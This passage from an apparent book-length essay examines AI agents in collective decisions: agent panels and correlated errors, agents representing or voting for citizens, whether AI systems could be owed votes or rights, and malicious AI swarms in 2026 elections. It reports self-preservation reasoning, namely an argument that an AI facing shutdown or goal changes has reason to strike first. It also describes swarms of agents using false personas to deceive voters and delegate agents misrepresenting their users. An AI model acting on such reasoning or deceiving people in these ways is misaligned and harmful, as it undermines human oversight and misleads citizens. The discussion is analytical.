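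### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

A panel can face a further problem even if its agents are independent and competent. Suppose three agents assess Ana's loan application for a bank that lends only to applicants with both a sufficient income and a sound credit history.

| | Is her income sufficient? | Is her credit history sound? | Should the bank lend? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
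| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent has applied the rule correctly, but the majority's views contradict each other. Most agents think Ana meets the first condition and most think she meets the second, but most would refuse her the loan. She gets the loan if the panel votes on the conditions and then applies the rule, but not if it votes on the loan directly.

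*Judgment Aggregation*, a survey of the field, traces the problem to a paradox that Kornhauser and Sager found in court decisions. Philip Pettit extended the paradox to groups in general, calling it the discursive dilemma, and he and Christian List turned it into an impossibility theorem. Roughly, a group cannot guarantee consistent judgements if it accepts any consistent set of votes from each member, counts every member equally, and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

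More sophisticated procedures do not remove the need to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes distance-based methods, which select the consistent set of judgements closest to those of the members. In Ana's case, granting the loan because she meets both conditions would overrule four of the nine individual judgements in the table. So would refusing it on income alone or on credit history alone. The method ends in a three-way tie, and someone has to decide how to break it.

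Voting on each condition separately can approve more people than voting on the loan itself, but never fewer, because a majority that would grant the loan must also accept each condition. The table shows how often a panel of three would approve different applicants if each agent independently judged each condition correctly 80% of the time.

| Applicant | Vote on the conditions | Vote on the loan |
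| --- | --- | --- |
| Meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| Meets only one | 9% | 7% |
| Meets neither | 1% | 0.5% |

A bank that votes on the conditions separately turns away fewer good applicants than one that votes on the loan itself, but it also makes more bad loans, so the bank has to decide which mistake is worse. Similarly, if a court convicts only when the defendant committed the act and intended it, it will convict more people, including more innocent ones, by voting on the two questions separately than by voting on the verdict. A court that considers punishing an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one therefore has a reason to vote on the verdict.

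The choice of procedure also affects how well the bank can explain the panel's decision. If the panel votes on the loan itself and refuses Ana, the bank can't honestly tell her which condition the panel thinks she failed, because for each condition, most members think she passed. If the panel votes on each condition instead, the bank can give her consistent reasons for the decision, but two of the three members oppose that decision.

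Three copies of a model that always agree will never run into the dilemma, but only because they amount to a panel of one.

### Panels in courts, hospitals and public offices

Institutions often require several people to agree before taking serious action. Suppose a benefits office stops a payment only if three AI agents all find fraud, and each agent wrongly suspects 10% of honest claimants. If the agents err independently, the office will wrongly stop payments to about 10 of every 10,000 honest claimants. If they always err together, it will stop payments to about 1,000. The written rule is the same in both cases, and a claimant who hears that three agents agreed cannot tell whether their errors are independent.

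The same problem affects second opinions and appeals. A patient or claimant who asks for one expects a fresh judgement, but a second panel of agents built on the same model may repeat the first panel's mistake and make it look better supported.

Members of human panels are not independent either, since judges attend the same law schools and doctors read the same textbooks. The agents on an AI panel could therefore share many errors and still be more accurate than the officials they replace. That may justify using the panel, but not treating the agents' agreement as extra evidence. An office can measure how reliable the agents' agreement is by testing the panel on past cases with known answers and counting how often its unanimous verdicts are wrong.

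Disagreement among agents shows where errors are more likely. In Shu's full set of 600 programs, the panel's first verdicts were right in 65% of the cases that split four to three and in 86% of the others. A human reviewing only those close cases would have checked 16% of the programs and seen about a third of the panel's errors. This works only if the institution records each agent's vote before the agents see one another's, and Shu recommends making any outside checks at that stage too.

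Telling one agent to play devil's advocate is a weaker safeguard. An agent that objects to everything doesn't help identify which decisions are wrong, though it may raise a point that others missed. Dissent is more informative if the agents run on models that have been shown to make different errors, or if they look at different evidence. Letting a dissenter overrule the majority is also risky. In earlier work that Shu describes, a model read the whole debate and could overturn the result, but more than half of its reversals were wrong.

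The jury theorem and its corrections apply only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a claimant earned what she said. How the office should handle a doubtful claim also depends on what people want, and more accurate agents cannot settle that. Even on factual questions, whoever designs the panel must decide how many agents must agree and what they vote on. A software supplier could make these choices without anyone at the office noticing. In the loan example, asking each agent about the two conditions instead of about the loan would raise the approval rate for qualified applicants from 70% to 80%, with the same models and lending rule.

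## AI agents as representatives of citizens and as voters themselves

When a decision depends on what people want, AI agents might help by finding out citizens' views and then speaking or voting on their behalf. More speculatively, some agents might come to have interests of their own and be owed a vote because of them.

### Predicting, advising, mediating and deciding

Suppose Ana's city holds a referendum on closing a main road to cars to make room for a cycle lane. An AI agent could predict Ana's vote, perhaps on behalf of a polling firm. It could advise her by reading the proposal and recommending a vote, which she could follow or ignore. It could mediate by collecting the views of Ana and her neighbours and drafting a plan that most of them could accept. Or it could decide for her by casting her vote.

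These roles can overlap. If Ana always follows her agent's advice without reading it, the agent is in effect making her decisions. The roles still need different justifications, because a wrong prediction misleads a pollster and Ana can reject bad advice, but a vote that an agent casts wrongly still counts toward the result.

### How an agent learns what a person thinks

The crudest method is to infer a citizen's views from those of similar people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from 267 Brazilians who chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes during the 2022 presidential election. Six language models learned from the choices of half the participants and from traits such as their age, education and political leaning, then predicted the other half's choices. The best model was right 77% of the time and several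 others about 70%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models mostly did better than assuming that everyone prefers their own side's proposals, but they predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives' and graduates' better than non-graduates'.

The models are now old, and newer ones may predict better, but they would still give the same forecast for two people with the same description. The method is therefore better suited to estimating what a group thinks. In Gudiño-Rosero's work, a sample of 5% of participants explained about 30% of the variation in the proposals' popularity, and adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75%.

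An agent can also learn a person's views by interviewing them. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew) describes a Stanford class in which thirty students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later be used to test an agent. Each student then discussed their views with an agent, which tried to predict the ten votes. The agents were right 62% of the time on average, but two predicted all ten votes correctly. One of those two students had asked her agent for the questions it expected her to find hardest, and the other had asked his agent to argue with him. If all the agents had been equally accurate, the chance of two or more perfect scores would have been only about 3%, so the style of interview may matter.

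One test of an agent's accuracy is whether its votes match those of the person it represents. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, which compares how satisfied participants could expect to be with a group's decision if they took part themselves and if agents replaced some or all of them. The measure is the largest difference between the two over all the decision procedures under consideration. A good representative can phrase things differently from the person it represents, as long as the result is as good for the people involved.

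The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on discussions among groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models on the critiques of 1,828 people and had them write critiques on behalf of 462 others. Another model then scored the revised statements by estimating how much the participants would agree with them; the researchers did not ask the participants themselves. Even when the larger trained model replaced everyone's critique, the revised statement scored almost as well as the one based on the participants' own critiques. Models without this training did clearly worse.

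This test can also make a representative look better than it is. If the city approves the cycle lane by 60% to 40%, an agent that chose Ana's vote by tossing a coin would leave the result unchanged and so count as a perfect representative. Taking the worst case over many procedures guards against this, because her vote might matter more under another one. But the experiment used a single mediator, which tended to disregard unusual critiques. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, untrained models still lowered the estimated agreement. However, another model's ratings of how closely each revised statement matched the original differed little between trained and untrained models. An agent that misrepresents someone with an unusual view may therefore have little effect on the group's statement. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulating decisions, and do not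 recommend them as substitutes for people.

### From the Habermas Machine to Habermolt

The mediator in that experiment was the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned public discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner, which participants then criticise. In studies with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, so professional mediators might have done better.

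The machine predicts each person's preferences, but people write the opinions and judge the result, so they can notice when a prediction is wrong. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a public website, removes most of this checking. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins discussions on a schedule. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that others propose. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them.

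Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, only eight had ever revised one. Other evidence suggests that the agents were less accurate than the low number of revisions might imply. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.75) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.65). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents often filled gaps in their notes with the model's usual answer.

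Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement. Statements that agents recognised as close to their users' views tended to be vague, and statements specific enough to act on lost support. Everyone in Ana's city may agree that "the city should make cycling safer", but that doesn't settle whether to close the road.

### Pluralistic agents

In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked agents to write policies in ordinary language, and in 1,000 discussions the agents agreed as soon as they could. The researchers then avoided such vague agreement by making the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities in AI safety, so that more money for one meant less for another.

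An agent's influence was measured by how close the final budget came to the one its user wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If Ana wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the score is 80.

In 5,947 discussions with simulated users, agents had more influence if their users told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more than those running on four other models. None of these advantages depends on how good a user's reasons are. Equal representation in a discussion therefore doesn't guarantee equal influence, and people who know how to instruct an agent may gain here as they do in bargaining.

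The researchers then had 746 people in the United States try three methods in random order. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone. When asked to compare the three, people gave average satisfaction ratings of 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for having an agent take their place, and 6.1 for having a single AI write the budget.

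Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between using the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each method. In the direct comparison, representation closed only a little over half of the gap. Most participants still thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one who disagreed felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

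No participant discussed the budget with other humans, so the study cannot show whether agents are a good substitute for a public meeting. When asked to compare the two, participants split evenly. About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

### Agents with real votes

AI agents have already voted in a few organisations, mostly decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), where members usually vote with digital tokens and those who own more tokens have more votes. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) classified 855 projects that combine AI with blockchains and found only ten that described agents taking part in governance.

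The best-documented trial took place in the DAO that governs Arbitrum, a blockchain network. In September 2024, the DAO lent 7 million tokens' worth of votes to a pool run by a group called Event Horizon, so that people with few tokens could have more say. Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, gives the target as 2,625 participants, but only 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal during the first six months.

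In *The mission*, Event Horizon concluded that following the debates took too much work. It let users set up an agent by answering questions for under two minutes, after which the agent voted on their behalf indefinitely. The number of voters rose from about 10 to 150 in two weeks. The group wrote that "There's nothing special about manually clicking a button to vote" and that 10,000 agents with a hypothetical 90% accuracy would be better than ten humans.

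Other members objected that they had lent the votes to people, not AI agents. In May 2025, L2BEAT's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* called for a vote on whether to approve the change and how much voting power the pool should keep. One member wanted to leave all 7 million votes in place because the DAO was struggling to reach the minimum turnout. On that reasoning, the agents would have been useful whatever they voted for. The DAO cut the pool to 100,000 votes, and its administrators began returning the rest, according to an update in the same thread. A tally posted there shows that the pool itself supported the cut by 189 votes to 25, with three for ending the loan altogether. That may reflect what the users wanted, but Event Horizon had already publicly backed the proposal.

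The dispute was more about consent than accuracy. Members who had agreed to give more people a vote had not agreed to let software vote for them, even if it voted well.

Simulations can't establish how accurately agents represent people either. *DAO-AI* (2025) reports that an agent's simulated votes matched the final result about 93% of the time. If 93% of proposals pass, an agent that approved everything would match just as often. Matching the majority also doesn't show whether an agent represents any particular member.

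Agents also advise large investors. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's asset-management arm has replaced outside advisers with Proxy IQ, an AI platform that analyses more than 3,000 company meetings a year. The arm manages more than $7 trillion for clients (Fortune, 2026). Proxy IQ recommends votes to JPMorgan's portfolio managers and does not represent the clients. The Living Library's *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* summarises a further-reaching proposal to train an AI on each shareholder's preferences and let it vote.

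### Whether an agent should vote for a citizen

The main argument for letting agents vote is that many people have no time to study what they are voting on. In *I Built an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall notes that Californians faced ten statewide propositions in November 2024, with a 128-page official guide. Richer and older people also tend to vote more, so an election can misrepresent the population even if every voter is well informed.

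Suppose Ana's city has a million eligible voters. The 600,000 without a car want the cycle lane, but only 40% of them vote. The 400,000 with a car oppose it, and 70% of them vote. The table shows what happens if agents vote on behalf of everyone who stays at home, and vote as that person would have 80% of the time.

| | For the lane | Against the lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who vote themselves | 240,000 | 280,000 |
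| Agents for the absent | 312,000 | 168,000 |
| Total | 552,000 | 448,000 |

Sixty percent of residents want the lane. It loses the vote without agents but wins with them, even though one agent in five votes the wrong way.

This works because the agents are equally accurate for both sides. Suppose instead that 47% want the lane, everyone uses an agent, and the agents are right for 95% of supporters but only 85% of opponents. They are right about 90% of the time overall, as in Event Horizon's illustration, yet the lane wins with 52.6% of the vote. Adding voters would not help, because the errors would still favor the lane. The gap between liberals and conservatives in the Brazilian study shows that unequal accuracy is a real possibility.

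Even if an agent could predict a citizen's vote perfectly, one objection to letting it vote for her is that voting is an act, not a prediction. If a bank knows for certain that Ana would sign a loan agreement, she still owes nothing unless she signs it. Similarly, a citizen takes part in making a decision when she votes, but not when someone else correctly guesses her vote. Elected representatives also decide things for people, but voters choose them in public and can remove them.

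This objection is strongest against an agent that votes based on a profile. It has little force if Ana tells her agent to vote for the cycle lane and the agent only delivers her choice. A general instruction such as "vote for whatever helps cyclists" falls in between, because the agent has to decide what helps. Edmund Burke told his electors in 1774 that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". But a politician can defend that judgment in public and lose office over it. An agent that votes as Ana would "if she had more time" uses the same freedom, although no one, including Ana, can check what she would have thought.

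People's views can also change during a debate. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had represented them. Some of that change may only reflect people answering the same question twice, but the small difference between the two averages suggests that people can still reconsider their views when an agent represents them. However, these participants stayed through the whole process. On Habermolt, where agents take part while their users are away, hardly anyone returned to revise an opinion.

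To debate on someone's behalf, an agent also needs to know how much that person cares about each issue. An agent that knows only Ana's yes-or-no answers cannot tell which issues she would concede to win on another. When the Stanford students' agents could trade votes in a mock legislature, one voted against all its student's preferences, another switched its vote on the issue its student cared about most, and several made concessions for votes they already had.

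The objection I find hardest to answer is that voting agents could give a few people power over many votes. Hall built an agent to imitate a large advisory firm and found that it agreed with the firm on over 90% of 35 proposals, but that small changes to its instructions noticeably altered the result. Misleading text in a proposal could also change an agent's recommendation. If one supplier's agents cast 30% of the votes in a referendum and a new version switches one in ten of those votes from yes to no, the margin moves by 6 percentage points. Each user would see only their own agent's vote. Keeping records for users would make such changes easier to detect, but a record that proves how someone voted also makes it easier to sell the vote, which the secret ballot exists to prevent.

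Advice and mediation by agents avoid much of this danger as long as people still judge the result and cast the vote. They would also help most with the problem of time. Unequal turnout is a better argument for letting agents vote, but a city can first try measures that leave the decision with people, such as automatic registration, postal voting or a paid day off.

### Voting on the AI system instead

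Citizens could also vote on how AI systems work. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory to AI development. This theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. The paper identifies several stages at which the people affected could have a say, including deciding whether to use AI for a task at all, which data to collect, how to label the data, and what the system should optimise.

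The agents at the benefits office from the previous section will sometimes stop an honest claimant's payment, and making this rarer means missing more fraud. Suppose seven residents say how many wrongly stopped payments per 10,000 honest claimants they would accept, and answer 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 200. The average is 46 and the median is 20. If the last resident says 2,000 instead of 200, the average rises to 304, but the median stays at 20. Someone who wants a number above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating, which is one reason social choice theorists often recommend it for questions of this kind. In a discussion between agents, by contrast, a user can gain influence just by asking their agent for longer messages.

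A vote like this uses people's limited time well, because one decision governs thousands of cases. The agents then apply a rule that people chose, so nobody has to guess what each citizen would have said.

The proposal is an untested framework. Bachmann and colleagues accept that few people can judge technical choices such as a model's architecture, and suggest that civil-society groups or regulators could represent those who cannot. Someone must also decide who counts as affected and how much weight each group gets, and the researchers say this decision should itself be democratic. A vote also has no effect unless the developer or the office is required to follow it.

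### Whether an AI system could be owed a vote

So far, each agent has voted for a person. The argument that an AI system could be owed a vote for its own sake has three premises:

1. Some AI systems have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them.
2. Anyone whose interests a government's decisions affect should have political standing.
3. Political standing means having an equal vote.

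If all three are true, some AI systems should have equal votes. But nobody has established that any current system has interests. Philosophers disagree about whether interests require conscious experience or whether having goals is enough. A system's own statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing will generate descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any.

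Having interests may entitle a being to political consideration without entitling it to a say in decisions. A decent government considers the suffering of dogs when it writes animal cruelty laws, but nobody thinks dogs should vote. Young children also have interests, and adults represent them. An AI system that could understand a ballot would be harder to exclude from voting than a dog or an infant.

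The claim that everyone with standing should have an equal vote works for humans partly because they are easy to count and slow to multiply, but software is hard to count and can multiply quickly.

### The copying problem

Suppose a city of one million human voters also gives a vote to every AI system that has interests, and one such system copies itself until there are 1,000,001 instances. If they all vote the same way, they win every referendum, even if every human votes against them. Whoever pays for the computers could in effect buy the result. Human parents also raise future voters, but each child takes about eighteen years and may disagree with them.

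It is also unclear what should count as one voter, since a single model may be holding a million conversations at once. The city could count the model as one voter, count each conversation separately, or choose something in between. If it gives one vote to each distinct model, a developer can gain votes by making slightly different versions. If it counts conversations, a voter may exist for only five minutes.

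The city could instead reserve a tenth of all votes for AI systems. This protects the human majority, but a system could still gain a larger part of the reserved share by copying itself. If ten systems split the tenth equally, each controls 1% of the city's votes. If one of them then makes 90 copies of itself, it and its copies control 9.1%.

Another rule would divide a system's vote among its copies, so that a system gains no voting power by copying itself. But copies can lead different lives and come to want different things. Two copies would then be distinct beings with interests as strong as any other voter's, yet each would have only half a vote. The city must therefore limit copying, refuse votes to new copies, or give up equal votes.

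Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds' moral claims could come to outweigh those of humans, for example through mass copying or because a single digital mind might have much stronger interests than any human. They argue that ignoring such claims could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. They recommend reforming institutions and planning in advance which kinds of minds to create.

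They also suggest that the conflict over resources may be milder than it looks. In a very rich future, humans could live extremely well even if digital minds had 99.99% of everything. But a group with only 0.01% of the votes can be outvoted on every issue that matters to it. If digital minds could vote, humans would need protections that a majority could not remove.

### Rights short of a vote

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) argues for giving some AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, in order to protect humans. The argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. It concerns future systems that are as capable as people and have their own goals. If humans can switch off such a system or change its goals whenever they like, it has a reason to strike first, and humans who expect this have a reason to act before it does.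 This is a social dilemma in which both sides may choose conflict although both would prefer peace. A system that can own what it earns and enforce its contracts has something to lose from conflict, and repeated trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace.

The argument holds only if both sides expect the courts to be fair and the AI system gains more from trade than from taking control. A system powerful enough to ignore the courts would not need their protection. But contract and property rights avoid part of the copying problem, because copying a system does not automatically multiply its wealth as it would multiply its votes if it could vote. Wealth can still buy political influence, so a rich population of AI systems could gain power without voting.

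Pope Leo XIV objects more generally to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. On October 30, 2026, he told a group of scientists that doing so risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). In the booksellers' case, for example, if bordeebook's pricing program had been a legal person with no money, its owner could have told the library to sue the program instead.

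Salib and Goldstein could reply that a system able to own property can also pay damages. It can do so only if it owns enough, so a law would need List's requirement of assets or insurance, or would have to keep the owner liable as well. The Pope's objection has less force against a rule that merely protects AI systems from mistreatment, because such a rule gives humans a new duty without removing an existing one. It also leaves open whether any system has interests.

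Under current law, AI systems are not legal persons and cannot vote. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did in 2024. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Union never adopted the idea. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that only a person can be named as an inventor on a patent, and a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Albania's prime minister named an AI system, Diella, a "minister" in 2025, but the official decree made him responsible for it.

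Legal personhood would not necessarily give AI agents the right to vote. Companies are legal persons that can own property and sue, yet they cannot vote in most elections. Newark, Delaware, let companies that owned property there vote in a 2018 referendum, and one property manager cast 31 votes through companies he controlled. The city then changed its rules.

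## AI agents in public debate and elections

It is much easier to bar AI agents from voting than to keep them out of the debate before a vote. An agent can post in a neighbourhood group, write to a councillor or help collect signatures, and the people it deals with may not know it is software.

Whether this harms democracy depends on what democracy is supposed to achieve. Citizens govern themselves partly by participating, such as by voting, protesting and arguing, and partly by delegating work to representatives and officials who have more time and expertise. Participation shows politicians what people want and how much they care, and it helps people work out what they want. Both participation and delegation depend on the freedom to think, speak, meet, organise, vote and run for office.

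Election results are a poor main test of whether agents damage these values. So many things influence an election that researchers can rarely isolate the effect of one, and a tool that helps one party this year will probably help its rivals next time. Agents can also do harm without changing a result. Suppose Ana's city approves its cycle lane by a wide margin, but Ana and hundreds of other supporters had stopped speaking about it after agents flooded them with abuse. Those supporters lost much of their freedom to take part.

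### What counts as a malicious AI swarm

Researchers worry most about malicious AI swarms taking part in public debate. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) defines such a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses as they arrive. The agents also need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

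An older bot network lacks most of these features. Its accounts repeat a message on a schedule so that a platform's ranking software treats the message as popular. Platforms can detect these accounts because they behave too much alike. A campaign worker who asks a chatbot for fifty versions of a post isn't running a swarm either, because the worker still decides what to publish and where. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) arranges such cases on four levels.

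| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AI-assisted writing | Drafts, translates and varies messages | Run the whole campaign |
| 2. Coordinated false personas | Keeps many accounts in character | Direct what the accounts do |
| 3. Adaptive campaign | Changes messages and targets according to the response | Set the aim and supervise less |
| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate aims and reassigns tasks | Little after the start |

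They use "swarm" for systems at the third level and above, and they regard the fourth level as speculative. A swarm is not an agent society by Lee and colleagues' definition, because its agents share one goal. Its agents instead join a human society, where they pass for many unconnected members.

### How a swarm would work

Suppose a firm that wants to stop the cycle lane uses a swarm of AI agents to run 500 accounts in Ana's city. Each account has a name, a face, a neighbourhood and a record of what it has already said. For months the accounts may talk mostly about football and schools. A human team would need wages for those months, whereas agents can keep talking day and night at little cost.

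The swarm also has to reach the right people. Software can map who follows whom, find communities likely to be receptive, and give each agent the local slang and concerns. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents may be effective at the edges of a social network, where mobilisation often begins, so a swarm doesn't need famous accounts. Varied language and irregular posting times help the swarm avoid detectors that look for accounts that behave alike.

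Next, the swarm tests its messages. It might tell some residents that the lane will delay ambulances and others that it will ruin shops, then drop whichever claim gets fewer replies. Schroeder and colleagues think swarms with enough feedback could run millions of such tests, but the size of the audience limits what they can learn. If 3% of readers respond to one message and 4.5% to another, the swarm must show each message to about 2,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 3% from 3.15%, it needs more than 200,000 readers for each message, which together make up over 40% of the electorate in a city with a million voters. Replies are also a poor guide to votes, because a message that makes people angry enough to answer may not change what they think.

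The 500 accounts can then create the appearance of consensus. If 1,000 residents discuss the lane online and 600 of them support it, 500 false opponents bring the opposition to 900 of the 1,500 accounts, so a 60% majority for the lane looks like a 60% majority against it. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, so some real supporters may change their minds or keep quiet.

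Even someone who cares only about evidence can be misled. Suppose the city closes the road for a trial week, and Ana thinks residents are twice as likely to complain of traffic jams if the jams are real. One complaint doubles the odds that they are real, and ten independent complaints multiply the odds by 1,024. But if the firm's agents wrote all ten, and would have done so whatever the traffic was like, she learns nothing about the traffic from them. This is another case of correlated error, but here the firm has produced the correlation on purpose.

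A swarm may also affect later AI models, which learn from text on the web. Schroeder and colleagues point to "Pravda", a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, which suggests that they are mainly meant for the programs that collect training data. If this works, a person who never saw the original text could later get the same claims from a chatbot.

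No documented campaign has gone through all these steps. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend largely on how platforms rank and moderate posts and on whether people move to smaller groups or to news outlets they trust.

### Comments, petitions and ballot initiatives

Agents can also take part in the formal procedures that governments open to the public. Officials often judge support in these procedures by counting, so agents don't have to persuade anyone. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used automated software to submit over 7 million of them. Language models now make it easy to word every fake comment differently, so officials can no longer rely on duplicate text to detect fakes.

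In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) expects that AI may have its deepest effects on votes that citizens start by collecting signatures. AI can draft the legal text, find sympathetic voters, direct volunteers and tailor arguments to each reader. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where a secretly funded AI system does all this for a proposal to deport undocumented migrants. The signature drive takes days instead of years, false personas then argue for the proposal in thousands of forums, and it passes with 58% of the vote.

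Even without deception, the efficiency in this scenario would cause some of the trouble. Suppose a proposal in Ana's city needs 50,000 signatures. If volunteers collect ten an hour, the drive takes 5,000 hours, or 20 hours from each of 250 people. If volunteers collect 50 an hour because agents tell them which doors to knock on, 50 people giving 20 hours each are enough. Every signature is genuine, but the petition no longer shows that 250 residents cared enough to give that much time.

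The city could require 250,000 signatures, which would bring the work back to 5,000 hours for a campaign with agents. A campaign without agents would then need 25,000 hours, so the higher threshold would penalise groups that cannot afford good ones. Leaving the threshold alone would let small groups with little money put a question to the voters. Altman values such initiatives as safety valves for public discontent.

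His proposed safeguards include watermarks on AI-generated material, AI platforms run in the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks could help against false personas if operators use tools that apply them, but not against a fast campaign with genuine signatures. A longer wait between the signature drive and the vote would help more against such a campaign, because opponents would have time to organise. Comments that agents submit to express a real citizen's views, as in the previous section, also need different treatment from fabricated comments, although an official may not be able to tell them apart from the text alone.

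### What experts expect and what happened in 2026

*AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds. Sixty-three experts from eight fields proposed threats, countermeasures and opportunities. Of these experts, 47 rated the resulting 105 statements, and 44 later re-rated those on which the group had not reached consensus.

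The experts considered 29 of the 41 threats likely within two years. They rated false political narratives the most likely threat, and swayed elections the most severe but least likely. Across the whole list, likelihood was unrelated to severity. The experts therefore expect swarms to degrade the information people rely on more than to decide elections. Election threats still matter, because a 2% chance of one harm outweighs the certainty of another if the first is a hundred times worse. The ratings are opinions about something that few people, if any, have observed.

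In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying judgment, local knowledge and trusted accounts, and AI supplying volume and translation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report of October 8, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign that came to light before the US midterm elections of November 3. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. The Russian campaign set up a fake research centre aimed at Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk,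 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they worked for.

Neither campaign was mainly about the midterms. In mid-October, Drozdiak (2026) wrote in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that foreign governments were using AI to plan large propaganda campaigns, but that it was unclear whether they were using those methods to target the midterms.

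One foreign operation reached a large American audience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Independent researchers linked it to a Russian group. More than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, and the next morning Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the claim. The tools probably found it by searching the web, since developers don't retrain models overnight. A false story can therefore reach chatbot users within a day, long before it could affect the training of later models.

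Most of the visible AI in the campaign came openly from American political groups. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). One advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton. Such advertisements can mislead people, but a group that pays to promote one is at the first of the four levels.

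AI also gave many voters correct information. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an audit in which AI tools were right about 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible, though they were right less often in Spanish. Only 8% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot about the election, but far more may have seen AI answers without asking for them. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey which found that about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary.

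The lack of evidence for swarms is only weakly reassuring, because a good swarm would be hard to find. Platforms also give researchers little access to their data, as Schroeder notes in SINTEF's *Advarer mot påvirkning fra ondsinnede KI-svermer* (2026). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that federal agencies were cooperating less with states and technology companies before the midterms, so fewer people were sharing what they found. These obstacles to detection are not evidence that hidden swarms exist.

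### Whether agents can change votes

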